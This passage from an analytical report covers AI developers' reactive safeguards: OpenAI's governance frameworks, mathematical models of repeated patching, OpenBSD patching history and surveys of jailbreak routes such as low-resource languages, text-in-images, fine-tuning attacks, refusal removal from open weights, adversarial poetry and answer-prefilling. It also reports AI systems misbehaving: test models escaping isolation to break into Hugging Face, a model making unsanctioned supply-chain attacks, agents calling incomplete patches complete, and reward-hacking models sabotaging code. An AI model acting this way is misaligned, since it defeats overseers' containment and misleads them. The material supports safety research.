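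A year later, OpenAI (2026) included manipulation again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May to explain how it complies with laws in California and the European Union. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control over a model, the same four risks as the EU's code of practice. For manipulation, OpenAI expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release. Its risk assessments draw on investigations of incidents as well as tests, outside research and expert advice.

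A new access route can trigger a review before launch. The 2025 framework applies if OpenAI makes earlier safety reports out of date by letting people fine-tune an existing model, releasing its weights or adding a major feature. Staff then identify ways severe harm could occur, choose safeguards for each and decide how to measure whether the safeguards work. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide.

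This review could catch an old safeguard that fails on a new route. But it covers only severe harms, so it would miss a feature that merely made ordinary fraud easier. OpenAI also expects that most launches may need few new safeguards or stress tests, because it can reuse existing ones. Reuse saves work, but it could leave a gap if the protection doesn't carry over to the new route.

### Forecasts and repairs in 2026

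OpenAI warned in its 2025 framework that a model able to hack and act without human direction might get past the company's isolation and monitoring. About 15 months later, in July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sizov (2026), in a Ukrainian article on OpenAI's new safeguards, reports that the models got out by compromising a tool on OpenAI's network that had internet access.

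On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that its tests of Astra, a model it had not yet released, could not rule out "critical" hacking ability. Such results have also led developers to restrict access to some models or add safeguards before release.

Later that month OpenAI announced stronger monitoring and network isolation. Its representatives said these were not a direct response to the Hugging Face incident and that Astra's abilities had partly prompted them. The 2025 framework gives this account some support, since it had already promised an update before any model reached the critical level. But OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after the incident, and one of the new measures was meant to stop a single compromised service from giving a model internet access. The models had used a very similar route in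 July.

OpenAI said in November that the incident had shown that isolation alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). By then, the company was monitoring all internal uses that involved tools. OpenAI had forecast the danger well in advance, but it strengthened these particular defences only after they had failed.

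Forecasting also requires people to do it. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI accepted this overhead after both the July break-in and the Astra tests, so the timing cannot show which of them persuaded it.

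## How far repeated repair can protect a system

A company that fixes each failure after it happens could still end up with a safe system under some conditions. Majumdar and Chavan (2026) worked out those conditions mathematically in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. In each round of their model, testers look for attacks on an AI system, and developers repair whatever the testers find.

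### Covering a fixed list of attacks

Suppose that a finite number of attacks work against a system, and that the number never grows. Each attack is a prompt together with its circumstances, such as the earlier conversation and the tools available, because the same words may be harmless until the model can send email. Repeated repair will eventually stop all of these attacks if three conditions hold:

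- Discovery: in every round, testers have at least some minimum chance of finding each attack that still works.
- Repair: developers stop each attack that testers find before the next round begins.
- Retention: later changes to the system do not undo earlier repairs.

If each attack has at least a probability $\epsilon$ of being found per round, it survives one round with probability at most $1-\epsilon$ and $t$ rounds with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^t$. With $N$ attacks at the start, the probability that any still works is at most $N(1-\epsilon)^t$, which shrinks towards zero as testing continues. For 1,000 attacks, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being found per round, about 11,500 rounds are enough for a 99% chance that none is left.

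The average wait is shorter. Suppose that testers come across one of the 1,000 attacks at random in each round, including attacks that developers have already repaired, and that each repair stops only the attack in question. When $k$ attacks still work, a round finds one of them with probability $k/1000$, so the next new discovery takes $1000/k$ rounds on average. Adding up these waits gives

$1000 \times \left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{1000}\right) \approx 7{,}485$ rounds.

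Developers repair the first 500 attacks in about 690 rounds, but the last ten take about 2,900. A company that judged its safety by the early pace of repair would be far too optimistic.

Testing and repair take far fewer rounds when each repair stops a whole family of attacks. If the same 1,000 attacks form 20 equal families, and finding any member lets developers stop the whole family, the same calculation gives an average of about 72 rounds, roughly a hundredth as many. If only half of these repairs worked, the average would rise to 144 rounds, as long as the failed ones did not damage earlier repairs. This reduction is the main reason to repair by family, as some researchers have tried to do for AI agents. Repairing by family helps much less with a family that testers rarely come across.

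### New attacks and untested routes

The list of possible attacks rarely stays fixed, because developers keep giving models new abilities. For example, once models could read very long inputs, attackers could fill an input with sample exchanges that steered a model towards behaviour its safeguards were meant to prevent.

If the list of attacks grows without limit, the guarantee becomes weaker. Developers will eventually stop any particular attack, as long as testers keep a real chance of finding it, but some attack may still work at every moment, and a patient criminal needs only one. For example, if developers repair an endless series of attacks in order, one per round, they stop attack 500 in round 500, when attack 501 still works.

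Majumdar and Chavan use this distinction to answer Vassilev's proof that every fixed set of guardrails misses some attack. The proof holds for each version of a defence, but the missed attack can differ from one version to the next.

A new access route can do more damage than a longer list because it can break the discovery condition. Suppose developers have repaired all 20 families and then let users upload images, which creates a 21st. Testers who sample all 21 families equally will find the new one after 21 rounds on average. Testers who draw only on records of past abuse, which contain no images, have no chance of finding it, so it survives $t$ rounds with probability $(1-0)^t = 1$. Their results will still look excellent, because every attack in the records now fails.

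Even if every repair to an AI safeguard works and lasts, a new access route stays open until someone abuses it and the incident is recorded. Testers can then find similar attacks, but Majumdar and Chavan point out that the guarantee does not cover the harm caused by the first incident.

A company that owns a tool that could find the attack also has to keep using it, though testing of a route can decline after launch if it does so slowly enough. Suppose that the chance of finding the attack is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, as testers turn to other work. They will still find it eventually, because these chances add up to infinity. If the chance instead halves each round, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8 and so on, the total is only 1, and the testers have a 29% chance of never finding the attack.

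Developers also need to check that earlier repairs still work, because further fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Majumdar and Chavan suggest keeping a growing collection of the attacks that developers have defended against and rerunning all of them after every change. The collection should also include harmless requests, since a filter that blocked everything would otherwise pass.

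If a system's answers vary between attempts, blocking an attack in one retest is weak evidence that a repair works. An attack that still works 10% of the time will fail in 90% of single retests. Testers would need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

Repair can be useful before it is complete, because attackers may give up. In the second half of their paper, Majumdar and Chavan model a criminal who compares the likely gain from an attack with the effort of searching for one. The attack stops being worthwhile when

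$m\mu \ge \frac{vr}{c}$,

where $m$ is the rate at which the defender finds flaws, $\mu$ is the rate at which the defender repairs a break-in, $v$ is what the criminal gains for each unit of time inside, $r$ is how productive the search is and $c$ is what it costs. In their basic example, both of the defender's rates are 1 and the right-hand side is 4, and the criminal gets in half the time. Doubling both rates makes the attack unprofitable.

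Those numbers are illustrative, and the reasoning applies better to fraudsters than to fanatics. Someone who places an enormous value on causing harm has a very high $v$ and may be impossible to deter.

### A theorem in favour of reacting

Adam Barth and five colleagues argue the opposing case in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*. They prove a limit on how much worse a defender who learns from attacks can do than one who follows the best fixed plan.

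In their model, the defender has a fixed budget to divide among routes. Spending money on a route makes it more expensive to attack but never blocks it completely. The defender starts with no protection on any route. After each attack, the defender increases the weight of the route the attacker used, then divides the whole budget in proportion to the weights.

In symbols, a route's share is proportional to $\beta^{-a/w}$, where $a$ is the number of attacks on it so far, $w$ is how hard it is to defend, and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose that $\beta$ is 1/2 and every $w$ is 1, so each attack doubles the weight of the route:

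| Attacks so far | Typed text | File upload | Tool connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on text | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 on text, 1 on files | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 1 on text, 3 on files | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| 1 on text, 3 on files, 1 on tools | 17% | 67% | 17% |

In the version Barth and his colleagues analysed, $\beta$ moves closer to 1 as attacks accumulate, so the defender reacts less sharply to each new one. This keeps the defender from spending the whole budget on the latest incident.

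The theorem compares the attacker's average profit per attack against this defender with the profit against any fixed plan, including the plan that would look best in hindsight. With $n$ routes, $T$ attacks and a budget of $B$, the difference is at most

$B\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{2T}} + \frac{B(\ln n + k)}{T}$,

where $k$ is the average of $1/w$ over all the routes. For 20 routes with $w=1$, the attacker gains at most an extra 16% of the budget per attack over the first 100 attacks, and 1.3% over the first 10,000. The gap disappears in the long run, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defender has divided the money.

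A learning defender can also beat a planner who misjudges what attackers want. Suppose only one of ten similar routes leads to anything valuable. A planner who cannot tell which one it is would spend a tenth of the budget on each, but the learning defender would soon move most of the budget to the route attackers kept using.

In the table, the tool connection has no protection until somebody attacks it, which matches the claim about how new routes fail. The theorem allows for this failure and shows that the resulting loss can be small. A defender who knew about 20 routes in advance, but had no reason to favour any of them, would have put only a twentieth of the budget on each, so little protection is lost by not knowing about them. The loss also occurs only once per route, so it becomes small when averaged over thousands of attacks.

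The comparison somewhat favors the learning defender, because a real planner can change the plan. Barth and his colleagues say that similar results hold if the planner can change it a fixed number of times. A planner who reviewed every new route before launch would be harder to match.

### Whether AI misuse meets the theorem's conditions

The theorem applies only if no single attack is catastrophic, because the defender has to survive long enough to learn. Much AI misuse meets this condition. A scam message written with a chatbot can ruin somebody's finances, but the developer can study it and make the next one harder to produce. An attack with a biological weapon could kill thousands of people the first time. Barth and his colleagues say that reacting is a poor way to prevent catastrophes, since the defender may not get a chance to use what it learned. The theorem therefore does not justify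 waiting for an attack before adding safeguards against the severe harms that OpenAI's safety framework covers.

The defender must also be able to move resources without a penalty. AI developers can do this with some safeguards, for instance by assigning investigators or monitoring software to a different product. Refusal training is less flexible, because changing it means training the model again and checking that earlier repairs still work. If people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot update their copies. Companies' reluctance to remove old safeguards also makes it harder to move resources.

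Barth and his colleagues also assume that the defender sees which route the attacker used. A developer that runs a model on its own computers has records of what users did, although a request for help with a fraudulent email may look like ordinary office work. A developer normally has no records of what users do with downloaded copies.

The theorem also concerns budgets rather than individual patches. In the model, an attacker's costs rise gradually, which fits a security department deciding where to assign its staff. A patch, however, usually has no effect until developers finish it and then stops an attack completely. The result is best read as support for a company shifting its general effort in response to frequent, visible and limited abuse, and it does not establish that fixing one jailbreak after another will work.

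### Two decades of repairs to OpenBSD

Ordinary software provides a long record of patching. A released program contains a finite number of security flaws, so if repairs work, people should find new flaws in it less and less often.

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla (2004) could not confirm that repairs noticeably reduce the number of flaws left in a system. He examined four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0, with between 39 and 111 known flaws each. The rate at which people found flaws showed no clear decline and could have been constant for years. A constant rate would mean that each system had so many flaws that repairs hardly reduced the number remaining. But the counts were small and irregular, so a real decline could have been hard to detect.

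Rescorla also argued that announcing a flaw together with its patch can do harm, because attackers learn about it while many computers are still unpatched. Let $p$ be the chance that criminals would otherwise have found the flaw themselves. Announcing it reduces the expected damage only if

$p \times (\text{cost of secret attacks} + \text{cost of public attacks}) > \text{cost of public attacks}$.

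If secret attacks would cost $1 million and public ones $4 million, $p$ has to be above 80%. This objection is weaker for AI models that the developer hosts, because the developer can update them for everyone at once. It applies fully to models that people have downloaded.

Ozment and Schechter (2006) reached a more hopeful result in *Milk or Wine*. They criticised Rescorla's data for not reliably recording when each flaw first appeared. For their own study, they dated flaws from the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority. The study covered seven and a half years, starting with a release in May 1998.

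In the code that existed at the start of the period, people reported 58 flaws in the first half and 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found about two-thirds of the original flaws by the end. The process was slow, since half of the original flaws they found took at least 2.6 years to find.

OpenBSD's developers kept adding code, and 53 of the 140 flaws in the study came from those additions. The new and altered code in one early release, which included new encryption software, eventually had 33 reported flaws per million lines, compared with 8.6 for the original code. Ozment and Schechter suspected that more people look for flaws in security software, so the new code was not necessarily worse. The findings still show that adding a protection can give attackers something new to attack.

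Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the record to 22 years and 263 flaws. The number of known flaws per line of OpenBSD fell with almost every release, but in newly added code it rose and fell without a clear trend, so later programmers did not reliably write safer code. The web browser Firefox followed the same pattern between 2011 and 2020, although for most of that time it had nearly ten times as many flaws per line as OpenBSD at the same age.

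These results fit both halves of the coverage model. Old code behaved like a fixed list of flaws that slowly ran out, while new code kept adding to the list. OpenBSD improved overall because most of its code was old. In the last version Ozment and Schechter examined, at least 61% of the lines had not changed since 1998. An AI developer that replaces its main model every few months may benefit much less from age.

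Some of the improvement may not be real. Neither study measured how hard people were looking for flaws, so reports could have fallen partly because people lost interest. Recent releases also look safer than they are, because some flaws take years to find. In the longer study, a tenth of the OpenBSD flaws lasted more than seven years before a patch. OpenBSD is also a favourable case, because its developers inspected the whole program by hand instead of just waiting for reports.

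### When the repair itself fails

The coverage model assumes that repairs work, but they may not. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI agents patch flawed software and other agents attack the patched version. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defending agent changed the code.

That score exaggerates how often attackers got past a working patch, because the attacker also won if the patch broke the program or the program would not build. Each round continued from the last, so a defender in a bad position could lose many times in a row. The researchers examined only five rounds in detail. In one, a patch stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the patch and later succeeded. Attackers cannot always examine a repair this closely, though anyone can read the changes to open-source software.

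A separate set of tests better shows how narrow the repairs were. After a defending agent had stopped the original attack, the researchers tried others, and at least one succeeded in 92 of 524 cases (18%). Some of those cases involved unfinished patches, so the rate for final patches could be lower.

Agents did better when they only had to stop a known attack. On 209 flaws that were already public, a system using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a patch that stopped the attack 178 times. The model was older and the software was different, so the contrast with the 115 defeats is only suggestive. It is consistent with agents often repairing the example in front of them and missing other ways to exploit the same program.

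Agents also reported success too readily. In a sample of the work on software whose flaws were not public, Heldt and colleagues found 12 repairs with known scores that an agent had described as complete, and nine of them fell short of full marks. A developer who trusted such a report would believe an attack had been blocked when it still worked.

All of these patches were for conventional programs, where a developer can at least read the code and see what has changed. Repairing an AI model by training it adds another danger, because penalising the failures that a monitor detects may teach the model to hide them instead of ending them. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) showed this with a mathematical model.

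### Could safeguards make the first disaster worse?

Even repairs that work might do more harm than good. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safeguards could increase the danger from AI by postponing failure until systems are more powerful. They compare this to giving chalk to a climber who is certain to fall. The chalk improves her grip, so she falls from a greater height.

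Their argument has four premises:

1. An AI system will eventually fail disastrously. (They suggest counting an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be at its first such failure, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safeguards raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have reached by then.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things worse.

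It follows that we should not provide the safeguards. The philosophers present this argument as a puzzle. They expect most people to want to reject its conclusion, and they ask which premise is false. They do not apply the argument to ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, which do not make the instruments more dangerous over time.

Patches could fit the argument if they kept AI products acceptable to the public. A series of frauds and embarrassing mistakes might otherwise lead customers to leave or governments to intervene while the systems were still fairly weak. Instead, investment would continue and the systems would become more powerful.

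Cappelen and colleagues argue that safeguards depend on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety becomes harder and harder to achieve, while causing damage takes no precision. They are answering the optimistic view that disaster is not certain because safeguards may improve faster than the danger grows. Even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, a brief period in which danger was ahead could be enough to cause disaster.

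This answer supports the view that some risk will remain, but the argument needs much more than that. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an early disaster would kill 10,000 people, and that safeguards would delay it until a more powerful system killed 60,000. If a disaster is certain either way, the safeguards lead to 50,000 more deaths. If they also reduce the chance of any disaster to 10%, expected deaths fall to 6,000, compared with 10,000 without safeguards. In this example, safeguards reduce expected deaths whenever they bring the chance of disaster below one in six.

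The coverage model only partly supports the first premise. If the list of possible attacks grows endlessly, some attack may always work, but that doesn't mean an attacker will find it before the defender does, or that it will kill thousands of people.

Another reply is to look beyond the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues consider a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, the first attack will be the larger one on the town. Saving the village is still clearly right, since 2,000 fewer people die. Judging a safeguard by the size of the first disaster would give the wrong answer.

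The philosophers accept this for the terrorist but doubt that AI is similar, because an early disaster might make a later one less likely. They agree that if people responded to the loss of the village by protecting the town, the overall effect of safeguards would be complicated to work out.

The argument depends heavily on how people respond to early failures. The break-in at Hugging Face was far too small to count as the kind of disaster the argument describes, but OpenAI responded to it by strengthening its defences and carrying on. If larger failures had the same effect, allowing them to happen would lead to more repairs without stopping systems from becoming more powerful, and the harm to early victims would have achieved nothing that better testing could not.

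A third reply is to limit the damage from failures instead of trying to prevent them all. The philosophers object that this faces the same human limits and may also delay a failure until AI is more powerful. But they make an exception for safeguards that both help prevent failures and limit the damage. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher, and she could also grab them as she fell. A fall from a greater height might then do her less harm, so the second premise would no longer clearly hold. Similarly, a cap on how much money an AI agent can spend limits the loss whichever attack gets through.

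## Where AI safeguards were added, and how well they carry over to new routes

When OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, people could use it only by typing into a web page. OpenAI protected that route with refusal training and a text filter. Most other routes opened within the next two years. Developers usually launched these routes with their existing refusal training, and sometimes added a check designed for the new route.

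| Route | Early example | Safeguards at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Typed English | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Refusal training and a text filter |
| Other languages | ChatGPT, on the same day | The same training and filter |
| Tools | ChatGPT plug-ins, March 2023 | Existing refusals and a review of each plug-in |
| Very long inputs | Claude, May 2023 | Existing refusals |
| Downloadable weights | Llama 2, July 2023 | Refusal training |
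| Customer fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 Turbo, August 2023 | Automatic screening of the customer's examples |
| Images | ChatGPT, September 2023 | Existing refusals, with some extra training on images |
| Direct voice | ChatGPT, July 2024 | Existing refusals and a filter on the transcript |

Five of these routes opened within seven months in 2023, so developers were repairing several at once.

### Typed English and other languages

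Users got round ChatGPT's refusals within days of its release, for instance by asking it to play a character with no rules. Developers responded with more refusal training and later used classifiers alongside some models to catch the most dangerous requests.

By 2026, fixed disguises for harmful requests, such as codes and role play, had almost stopped working on the best-defended models. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked Anthropic's Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises succeeded in 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. An attacking model that revised its prompts after seeing the replies had much higher success rates of 8.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Fable 5.

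The newest model in the study, Fable 5.1, did worse than Fable 5. The revising attacker succeeded on 8.8% of requests, and a single persuasive rewording worked on 7.6%, compared with 0.4% for Fable 5. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the result suggests that a new version may not keep its predecessor's protection.

Other developers' models show a wider gap between known and adaptive attacks. In *aiXamine* (2026), a comparison of many models, Gemini 3 resisted 94.9% of a set of known jailbreaks but only 20% of attacks that adapted to its answers. GPT-5 fell from 98.8% to 75%, and Claude 4.5 from 99.5% to 96%. All of these attacks were typed text, so a fair comparison of two routes has to give the attacker the same chance to adapt on both. Otherwise, it may measure the attacker's persistence rather than a difference between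 the routes.

ChatGPT accepted languages other than English from its first day, so they were more like pictures in email, which spam filters had never covered, than a strictly new route. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages with little text online. GPT-4 complied with under 1% of the English requests and 53% of the same requests in Zulu. The figure rose to 79% when the attacker could try several such languages.

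That result is out of date, because developers have since trained their models on more languages and replaced GPT-4. A related weakness can remain in the safeguards around a model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, noted in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that a user and a capable model can converse in a language or code that a weaker monitoring model does not understand.

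### Images and voice

Image uploads let attackers move a harmful request out of the text. In *FigStep* (2023), Gong and colleagues put such requests into pictures of writing, and six openly available models complied with 82.5% of them on average. OpenAI's model had a detector for text in images, but the researchers got past it by cutting the picture into pieces.

*From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024), a survey of attacks on models that take images, attributes these attacks to the same failures of safety training that allow text jailbreaks, including mismatched generalisation.

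OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that the model avoided unsafe answers to harmful requests 95% of the time in text and 93% in speech, so nearly all the protection carried over to voice. OpenAI ran this test itself and made the speech by converting written prompts, so the test shows little about what a determined attacker could do with tone or accent. But it directly compares an old route with a new one, and the result goes against the claim that new routes are much weaker.

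Both results are from before 2025 and concern models that have since been replaced. They suggest that the kind of input matters less than how a developer prepares for it. OpenAI trained GPT-4o as a single model on text, sound and pictures together, whereas many early image models were language models with a separately trained image reader attached.

### Long conversations

Early chatbots could read only a few thousand words at a time, which left little room for an attack that fills the input with sample exchanges. Anthropic described this attack in April 2024 and reported that one safeguard made for this new route, which checked and altered the prompt before the model received it, cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one case.

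An attacker can also approach a harmful request gradually over several messages. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest figures. Before the researchers retrained it, Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available Chinese model, complied with 3.75% of a standard set of harmful requests. It complied in 80.5% of cases under X-Teaming, an attack in which several AI agents plan a conversation together and adapt it to the target's replies. For another model, Safin-1, the rates were 0.25% on the standard set and 64.8% under X-Teaming.

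X-Teaming also worked against four leading commercial models, with success rates ranging from 56.7% (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 84.9%.

These gaps do not show how much of the weakness comes from conversation length, because the attacker is also more skilled and gets feedback. In *ADVERSA* (2026), an attacking model succeeded four times in 15 conversations with three leading models. Three successes came with the first message and the fourth with the second, after the attacker reframed its request. The sample is tiny, and the attacking model refused some turns against one target. Still, the successful attacks did not need long conversations, so adaptation may explain more of the gap than length does.

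### Fine-tuning and downloadable weights

Customer fine-tuning shows the sharpest contrast between an old route and a new one. When OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, it screened their training examples for harmful content. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues trained the model on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. Training on ordinary, harmless examples also weakened its refusals, but much less.

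Stricter screening could catch openly harmful training examples. In 2024 Halawi and colleagues got around it by teaching GPT-4 a code with harmless examples, then supplying the harmful ones in that code. The trained model acted on 99% of harmful instructions written in the code, while its answers to ordinary questions still looked safe.

These figures are also historical, but the problem persists. In December 2025, UK AISI still listed fine-tuning services among the kinds of access that may create hard-to-fix weaknesses.

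Downloadable weights are different because users can remove the safeguards themselves. In 2023, researchers removed most of the refusal training from a version of Llama 2 for under $200. By May 2026, this had become easier. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, reprinted from the New York Times, describes a free method called Heretic that removes refusals from open models with very little effort. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told the newspaper that doing this had been very complicated a year earlier and that "now you can just do it from your phone".

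The user of a downloaded model can also switch off any classifier that came with it. Under the claim about new routes, the gap should shrink after the next patch, but here anyone who wants to avoid the patch can decline to install it. One possible remedy is to leave dangerous material out of the original training data, so that the model has less harmful ability to unlock. UK AISI calls the evidence for this early and is unsure how well it would work in practice.

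### Tools and agents

A harmful request can do more damage when a model has tools, because the model can carry out the task instead of describing it. In 2024 Kumar and colleagues found that models refused harmful requests less often when they controlled a browser than when they answered in chat. After people reworded the requests, agents built on GPT-4o attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks, and agents built on o1-preview attempted 63. Those counts reflect both the new route and the new wording, so only the comparison with chat is direct evidence about the route.

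Developers then began to test and train models for safety in agent tasks. The institute's researchers worked with OpenAI on the safeguards for ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, handled harmful requests to agents, including requests for help with fraud or planning violence, more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol had. This comparison doesn't show whether Astra is as safe when using tools as it is in conversation.

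One recent attack worked on both chat and agents. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute's testers found a jailbreak that got GPT-5.5 to give forbidden hacking help for every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including in long agent tasks. OpenAI updated its safeguards, but the institute could not check the final version because of a configuration problem. The attack suggests that chat and agents share a weakness, which we would not expect if the claim were right.

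Agents can also cause harm that no user requested. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models in simulated hacking tests. Astra's better record with harmful requests therefore did not extend to actions it took without being asked.

### Poems and other new wordings

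In May 2026 the New York Times reported that Italian researchers had used poetic language to get past the safety controls of 31 AI systems. The article seems to have merged two studies by the same group. One tested poetry on 25 models, and a later one tested other literary styles on 31.

For the first, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, wrote 20 poems that each ended in a harmful request. The models gave unsafe answers 62% of the time. Hand-picked poems might have been unusually effective, so the researchers also had an AI model turn 1,200 standard harmful requests into verse. They sent each request once in its original form and once as a poem:

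| Developer | Unsafe answers to prose | Unsafe answers to verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |
| All 25 models | 8.1% | 43.1% |

Three AI models judged the answers, and people checked a sample of the judgments. Each request had the same content in verse and in prose, so the comparison is good evidence that the form of a request can greatly affect how safely a model answers. It is also good evidence that the weakness is avoidable, because one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave slightly fewer unsafe answers to verse than to prose.

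Smaller models often gave fewer unsafe answers than larger ones from the same developer. GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to 6.1% of the 1,200 poems, GPT-5 mini to 3.7% and GPT-5 nano to 1.5%. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may do better because they fail to understand what a metaphor is asking for, or because they refuse whenever a request looks odd.

It is not yet clear which features of a poem help it get past safeguards. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) describes experiments that separately removed poetic devices of sound, vocabulary, grammar, structure and meaning. No single device was necessary or sufficient. The irregularities these devices introduce seemed to add up, so a patch against rhyme or metaphor alone would probably leave most of the weakness in place.

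The second study tried five other styles, among them folk-tale analysis, bureaucratic language and a mock theological debate. Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, found that 31 models gave unsafe answers to 3.84% of the original requests and about 55% of the rewritten ones. The debate worked best, at 64.7%, and a stream-of-consciousness memoir worst, at 36.8%. Newer models varied as widely as older ones had:

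- Claude Sonnet 4.6: 9.2%
- Claude Opus 4.6: 15.6%
- GPT-5.4: 30.2%
- Gemini 3.1 Pro: 73.2%

GPT-5.4's figure is much higher than GPT-5's figure for poems, but that doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse. Besides changing the style, the rewritten requests gave the model an analytical task whose correct answer would contain the harmful instructions. The researchers also told their AI judges to mark doubtful answers as unsafe, which may have raised every score.

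In *aiXamine*, Qwen3.5-27B resisted 99% of the attacks that adapted to its answers, nearly the best result of any model. In a separate study, it gave unsafe answers to 29.3% of the literary rewrites. Different judges scored the two tests, but such a large gap suggests that protection against one skilled attack may not carry over to another kind of wording.

Neither study tested a new access route. A poem is entered in the same text box as a plain question, so the operator has not added a route. The poems are still relevant to the claim because they show that refusals can depend on familiar wording, and a request inside an image or an agent's task also takes an unfamiliar form.

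### Three explanations

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed the most widely cited explanation, which has two parts. The first is mismatched generalisation, meaning that a model's abilities reach further than its refusal training. The second is competing objectives. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can set these aims against each other. For example, the attacker might make a harmful request and tell the model to begin its answer by cheerfully agreeing. The model tends to follow that instruction because it is harmless in itself, and text that begins by agreeing seldom goes on to refuse.

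Wei and colleagues concluded that a safeguard has to be as sophisticated as the model it protects. The poetry results fit this conclusion, since the models best able to interpret a difficult poem were often the ones that answered it. The problem of a monitor that cannot process the language of the conversation fits it too.

The same explanation suggests that attacks that fail separately may succeed together, because a combination is less like anything in the safety examples. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* tests this with compound attacks.

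A second explanation concerns where in an answer the refusal training takes effect. A model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a request $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it:

$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$

Training could make a harmful answer unlikely by lowering any of these probabilities. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi and colleagues studied the openly available Gemma and Llama 2 models and found that standard safety training mainly changes the first few probabilities.

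Suppose, with invented numbers, that training cuts the chance that a model begins its answer to a harmful request by agreeing from 90% to 1%, but an answer that begins this way still has a 95% chance of continuing to the harmful content. A plain request then succeeds just under 1% of the time, while an attacker who can supply the opening words succeeds 95% of the time.

If this explanation is right, refusals should be easier to bypass on routes that let the attacker control the first words of the answer. Anyone who runs downloaded weights can write those words, and some developers have let customers do the same when they send requests from their own code. Visitors to a chat page can only ask for a particular opening. The explanation also helps explain why ten examples could undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, since fine-tuning had to change only the first few words. Qi and colleagues proposed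 a form of fine-tuning that limits how much those early tokens can change.

Later work suggests that developers can make refusals extend further into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training a model in stages suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did, and made models more resistant when an attacker supplied the opening of the answer.

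*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) interrupted harmful answers partway through by inserting the marker that normally opens the model's turn. The model's internal activity at that marker distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, and the distinction became clearer the longer the answer had run. The model apparently still had the information it needed to refuse after it had begun to comply.

The third explanation is the only one that concerns agents in particular. Anthropic researchers tested it in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating was rewarded. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in other ways, such as sabotaging code. After ordinary safety training based on chat, it behaved well in tests that resembled chat but continued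 to misbehave in agent tasks.

This is close to a direct test, because the researchers applied one repair to one model and measured the result on both routes. It is a limited guide to misuse, because they had deliberately set up the bad behaviour, and much of it was the model's own conduct rather than obedience to a harmful user. More varied safety training was one of three remedies that worked, so the failure came from the choice of examples and not from a fixed limit of training.

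### Retraining that carried over to new attacks

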